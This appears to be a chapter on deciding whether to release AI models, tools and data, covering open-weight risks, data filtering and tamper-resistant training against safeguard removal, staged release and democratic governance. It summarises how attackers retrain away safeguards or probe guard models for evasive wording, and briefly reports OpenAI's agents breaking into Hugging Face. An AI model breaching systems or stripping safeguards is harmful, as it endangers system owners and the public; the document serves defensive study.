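ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit organisation launched in February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in France, to build and maintain open-source safety tools. In *ROOST*, Surman and Bdeir describe start-ups, charities and governments that want to use AI responsibly but lack basic safety tools that large technology companies have.

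Unlike most research competitions, ROOST plans to provide modular tools that an organisation can add to its own systems, along with technical experts to help install them. It also aims to remove child sexual abuse material from AI models and their training data. A shared tool is especially useful for this because a small company can't legally collect such material to train its own detector.

ROOST grew out of research at Columbia University that received a small seed grant from Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser. Surman and Bdeir compare it to the Mozilla, Linux and Apache foundations, which have maintained widely used free software for decades. They write for Mozilla, so they give a funder's view, and they wrote at the launch, before ROOST had produced much.

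Encouragingly, those foundations kept software going after its original developers moved on, which is when university projects tend to fail. But companies had strong commercial reasons to keep Linux working, because their products ran on it. A tool that helps a small clinic find doubtful photographs has few wealthy users with the same interest. ROOST relies on backing from large technology companies as well as philanthropies. Having several funders protects it better than a repository owned by one company, as long as no single funder pays for most of the work.

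Uncertainty tools for medicine would need similar maintenance. Hospitals that use the same kind of camera could share the cost of one maintainer, who would rerun the tests whenever the camera's software or the network changed. The maintainer would also see which referrals turned out to be right, and could add the hardest new cases to the next challenge.

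## Deciding what to release and who decides

A team that has built a tool or trained a model has to decide how much of it to publish. The decision is usually easy for a program that measures a network's uncertainty. It is harder for the weights of a powerful general-purpose model, because the team can't take them back if someone uses them to do harm.

### Five things a team can publish

One project may produce test data, defensive code, a guard model that screens text, the weights of a general model, and training data. Their benefits and risks differ so much that the team should decide separately whether to release each one.

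| Release | What outsiders gain | Main risk | Case for openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | A common way to check systems | Developers train on the answers, or patients lose privacy | Strong, if part stays private |
| Defensive code | Protection they couldn't program themselves | Attack programs for testing also help attackers | Strong |
| Guard model | Screening on their own computers | Attackers can practise on a copy | Fairly strong |
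| General model weights | Inspection, adaptation, independence | Misuse that nobody can monitor or stop | Disputed for the most capable models |
| Training data | A check on what a model learned | Private or dangerous material gets out | Depends on the contents |

Releasing code for attacking image classifiers helps attackers, but they can write their own from published papers. It also lets outsiders test defences, and a defence that no outsider has tried to break is probably weaker than it looks. The case for releasing guard models is less clear, because an attacker who downloads one can search for wording that gets past it without being detected. But without free guard models, many small applications would have no screening at all, and a clinic that uses one can still keep its own threshold, policy and permissions private.

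Developers can release or withhold training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied how to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a language model. They published their models and code but withheld the documents their filter had removed, which would have been a ready-made collection of dangerous material.

### The dispute over open weights

Anyone with a copy of a model can check its developer's claims, including by reading the model's internal states, which companies rarely let outsiders do with closed models. They can also adapt the model to needs the developer overlooked. Seger and colleagues describe how more than 1,000 volunteers around the world spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. A clinic can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to another company.

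No provider can withdraw an open-weight model, either. By contrast, after SpaceX bought the company behind Cursor, a coding program, OpenAI said that Cursor would lose access to its models from November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Cursor's customers had no say in the decision, which OpenAI made because it couldn't be sure SpaceX would respect its contract.

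Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, Hugging Face used one of those models, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed a letter asking the US government not to limit open-weight models unduly. According to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, they argue that these models widen access, increase competition and give businesses more control. Some signatories sell computing services that people use to run such models, so they are not neutral, though they may still be right.

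The case for restricting release is that a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them, and anyone with a copy can train away the safeguards. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, close an account, or fix a flaw for every user at once, but it can't do any of this for copies that other people run themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Papadatos, a critic who spoke to The Next Web, adds that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital needs longer.

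Advocates of openness and advocates of restriction mostly have different models in mind. A clinic that wants to summarise letters privately doesn't need one of the world's best models for breaking into computers. The case for openness seems clearly stronger for models well below the frontier, but the case for restriction seems clearly stronger for a model that would give serious new help with mass harm. Such a model can still be released after a delay, but a mistaken release can't be undone. Inspection is the one benefit of openness that matters most at the frontier, and approved researchers can do some of it without a public release.

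### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in the weights, where further training can bring it back out. O'Brien and colleagues, who include Gal, tried to prevent the model from learning it at all. They worked with "proxy" knowledge, which is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Their filter works in three steps:

1. A language model draws up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
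2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contain too few to matter and pass straight through.
3. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those it considers too close to the subject.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one version, the team skipped step 3 and dropped every document that step 2 had flagged, about 8 to 9% of the total. For another, it used the classifier on the last 50 billion tokens and dropped only about 5% of those documents.

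The standard four-option test of this knowledge can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

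The filtered models also withstood retraining on about 300 million tokens of closely related text, more than ten times what earlier defences could take. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on their safeguards either. This matters to practitioners because a clinic that adapts a downloaded model to its own notes could otherwise remove the safeguards by accident.

Filtering takes little compute. It took a day and a half on 80 H100s, or about 2,900 GPU hours, which would cost roughly $7,000 at the rental price Waibl and colleagues paid. But only someone who trains a model from scratch can use it. Training each of these models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token, or perhaps 16,000 GPU hours. That is more than one and a half times a UK Gateway award, and the resulting model is much weaker than those anyone can download.

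Filtering has several other limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with that tool could find the information without the model. This is less reassuring for a capable model that can explain and combine what it finds.
- Filtering seems to work on precise facts but not on behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. The team suspects that a model can produce abuse or go along with a harmful request without any specialised knowledge.
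- An attacker can retrain for longer than the team did. The team expects good training material to be the harder thing to get, since the research dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, but it did not test this.

The evidence also comes from multiple-choice tests of small models that weren't trained to follow instructions, so it doesn't show how filtering would affect a leading model that can plan an experiment.

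### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training applies the idea of adversarial training to a model's weights. The developer simulates an attacker who tries to restore the dangerous behaviour, then adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. The goal has a familiar min-max form:

min over *w* of [ loss on harmless tasks + λ · max over attacks *a* of harm(*a*(*w*)) ].

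Here *w* stands for the weights, *a*(*w*) for the weights after an attack, and λ for how much protection matters compared with usefulness. As with images, the attacks included in the simulation limit how well the defence works.

O'Brien and colleagues considered one such method, TAR, but left it out because it requires a lot of compute and is hard to get working. In earlier tests, it had also resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent. They instead tested a related combination of circuit breaking and latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking trains small add-on weights that keep the model's internal states the same on harmless text and scramble them on harmful text. Latent adversarial training then disturbs the internal states in ways designed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave well anyway.

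A team can apply both methods to a model it has downloaded, so these methods need far less compute than filtering. The table shows how each approach performed.

| Threat | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Holds | Holds |
| Retraining on harmless text | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Retraining on related text | Holds for as long as the team tested | Fails much sooner |
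| Dangerous documents supplied with the question | Fails | Holds |
| Retraining and documents together | Fails | Fails |

The approaches complement each other, and models with both did best overall, but even these models failed when an attacker retrained them and also gave them the documents. The team also tried teaching models false biology, which didn't help and often made things worse. These defences make misuse harder, so a developer that publishes weights should use them, but they don't yet justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous without them.

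### How much time restriction buys

If one company keeps a model closed, another will eventually release an equally capable one with open weights. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months.

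The lag in cyber capabilities seems somewhat longer. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI's first public analysis, from July 2026, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. The two groups used different tests, so it isn't clear whether the lag is still shrinking.

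All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. Part of that difference may arise because some companies that host open models for private tests run the models in a degraded form.

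When the leading closed developers all keep their models closed, everyone gains roughly four to eight months before open models catch up. A single developer of open models gains much less time by withholding one. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and it scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index. If Moonshot had kept it closed, people could still have downloaded GLM-5, from another Chinese company, 15 days later. GLM-5 scored 146.6, a difference within the margin of error.

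The delay helps only if defenders use it. AISI calls it "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. Half a year is enough to find and fix many software flaws but not to replace a hospital's old computers, and it would probably do little against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for. The delay recurs with each new generation of models, so defenders always get some warning but have to keep up every time.

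### Staged release and controlled access

A developer can release a model in stages, as an option between full release and secrecy. Seger and colleagues describe publishing a smaller or weaker version first, watching how people use it, and reassessing the risks before publishing a stronger one. This also gives society time to adapt.

Another middle course is to control access. The developer can host the model and let outsiders send it questions, give the weights only to approved researchers, or publish everything except one essential part. Hosting gives the developer the most control, because it can see what users do and end their access. Sharing weights with approved people is much less secure. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model case by case, and they leaked online within about a week.

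Weights are likely to leak when many groups hold them. If 200 groups hold the weights and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. A developer should therefore give weights to many groups only if it would accept the public having them.

Withholding code can also fail. Google researchers published a technique for imitating the style of images but withheld the code because of the risk of deception. Seger and colleagues report that one person reproduced the code in 11 days and then released it. Withholding works better when the missing part is expensive to recreate, such as the weights of a large model.

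Staged release only makes sense if the developer would stop the release over a bad finding. Before the first stage, it should write down which findings would prevent the next one. It should also host the model before publishing any weights, because it can detect misuse in a hosted model's logs but can't monitor downloaded copies. Some dangerous uses will still not appear in the logs, since people who plan serious harm may wait for the weights.

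### Who should decide

The developer usually decides alone. The US government has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but according to The Next Web, it doesn't cover open-source models so far.

Seger and colleagues argue that a fair public decision to restrict a model takes priority over wider access. The public could also license particular people to use the model for everyone's benefit. On this view, a company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model in the name of democracy may be overriding the public's wishes.

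This is persuasive on legitimacy, because the people who would bear the risk currently have no say. It is harder to determine which public should decide. Weights published in one country reach every country, so a national vote to release them imposes a risk on people who had no vote. A national vote to restrict them may achieve only a few months' delay if developers elsewhere publish similar models. Neither problem is a reason for companies to decide instead, because their decisions affect people abroad just as much and have less of a domestic mandate.

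### Levels of democratic governance

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Democracy Levels framework, a scale for how much power an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. The levels are modelled on those for self-driving cars, where control passes gradually from the driver to the machine. A typical process would choose a representative group of people by lot, inform them, and have them discuss a defined question. The table applies the levels to decisions about publishing a model's weights.

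| Level | Who has the power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The developer decides alone | Managers choose whether to publish |
| L1 | The public advises | A panel makes recommendations, and managers interpret them |
| L2 | The public writes the decision, but the developer can veto it by a process set in advance | A panel's release rules apply unless managers use that process |
| L3 | The public's decision is binding if it is feasible | Managers must follow the panel's rules |
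| L4 | Certain events automatically start a binding process | A panel meets whenever a model passes a danger threshold |
| L5 | The public also controls when and how such processes happen | Public bodies that check one another set the threshold and the panel's rules |

One organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. A higher level is not always better, because a badly informed or unrepresentative panel with binding power can lock in a bad decision. The framework therefore also includes criteria for the quality of the process, such as whether participants are informed and whether outsiders can understand what happened. Other criteria are whether the organisation can bind itself and whether the public trusts the process enough to accept the result.

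The step from L3 to L4 is especially important for decisions about weights. At L3 a company can still avoid public input by never asking for it. L4 could also be faster. If a developer starts to organise a panel only after training a model, most of the lag could pass before anyone decides, whereas a standing panel could act sooner. The standing panel would probably need confidential briefings, because a detailed public account of a model's dangers might help someone exploit them, but this confidentiality would make the panel's reasons harder for others to check.

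Companies have made a few attempts at public input. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow. The company removed duplicates, edited the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. It also used one of the principles to train a model for customers. By the framework's definitions this is L1, since Anthropic chose the question and decided what to do with the answers.

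Ovadya and colleagues also list OpenAI's grants for "democratic inputs", Meta's Community Forums and Google DeepMind's STELA project. They describe all three as early, imperfect experiments in setting company policy or deciding how models should behave. None gave the public power over whether to publish weights. Some of them worked at Meta and several at a foundation that promotes such processes, so they have reasons to be hopeful. They argue plausibly that democratic processes would cost companies less than later regulation or lost trust, but they have not shown it.

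A small team can reach L3 more easily than a large company can. A hospital that wants to publish a model trained on its patients' records could ask a panel of patients to write the conditions for release, and promise to follow them unless doing so would break the law. The patients bear much of the risk, and the hospital has no competitor four months behind it.

### A shared repository with one owner

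Decisions about release also depend on where people publish. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models and has 18 million users. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, confirmed that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* breaks the price down into $11.9 billion for the company and about $1 billion in shares to keep its staff.

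Nvidia had not completed its purchase of Hugging Face by late November 2026, but expects to do so in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. News broke on 28 October that the US Justice Department was asking about the deal (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Officials wanted to know whether it would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are routine in large mergers and are not evidence of wrongdoing.

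Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would keep hosting models from every developer and supporting other companies' chips. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because people who download models need chips to run them. It could still favour its own chips without banning others. The Indian Express mentions the worry that models on the site might run fastest on Nvidia's hardware. Rival chipmakers, who test and distribute their software through Hugging Face, may also trust the site less.

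Huang's resignation in November showed how much a promise can depend on one person. For less than two weeks, it was unclear whether his successor would share his enthusiasm for open models, until Huang returned on 23 November (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'*, 2026). A promise made in a blog post might not survive a change of chief executive, but a condition imposed by a regulator would.

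Hugging Face was already a private company, but the sale would give it an owner with a much larger interest in what people do with the models it hosts. The owner of such a site can change its rules, search results or prices, and can remove a model, but it can't delete the copies people already have. This makes dangerous weights a lasting problem, but it also protects everyone else from the owner, provided that licences allow people to share their copies. Private test sets, leaderboards and records of who may download what are harder to move, so a team that relies on them should keep its own copies and know where else it could host them.

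### A procedure for a team about to publish

1. List the test data, code, guard models, weights and training data separately, and decide on each one.
2. Remove anything that identifies a person or collects dangerous material in one place. Keep some test data private.
3. Write down the worst realistic misuse and check whether people can already download something equally useful for it. If they can, publishing adds little risk, so go to step 7.
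4. If they can't, have specialists test the model as an attacker would have it, with its safeguards removed and with search tools. If nobody can do this, don't publish the weights.
5. Choose the least open form that still provides the main benefit. For outside inspection, that may be hosted access for approved researchers.
6. If a wider release still seems right, do it in stages, and decide in advance what would stop the next stage. Let people who would bear the risk help set that rule.
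7. Publish the conditions under which the team tested the model or tool, its known failures, the name of whoever maintains it, and who made the decision to release it. Put copies on at least two sites with different owners.
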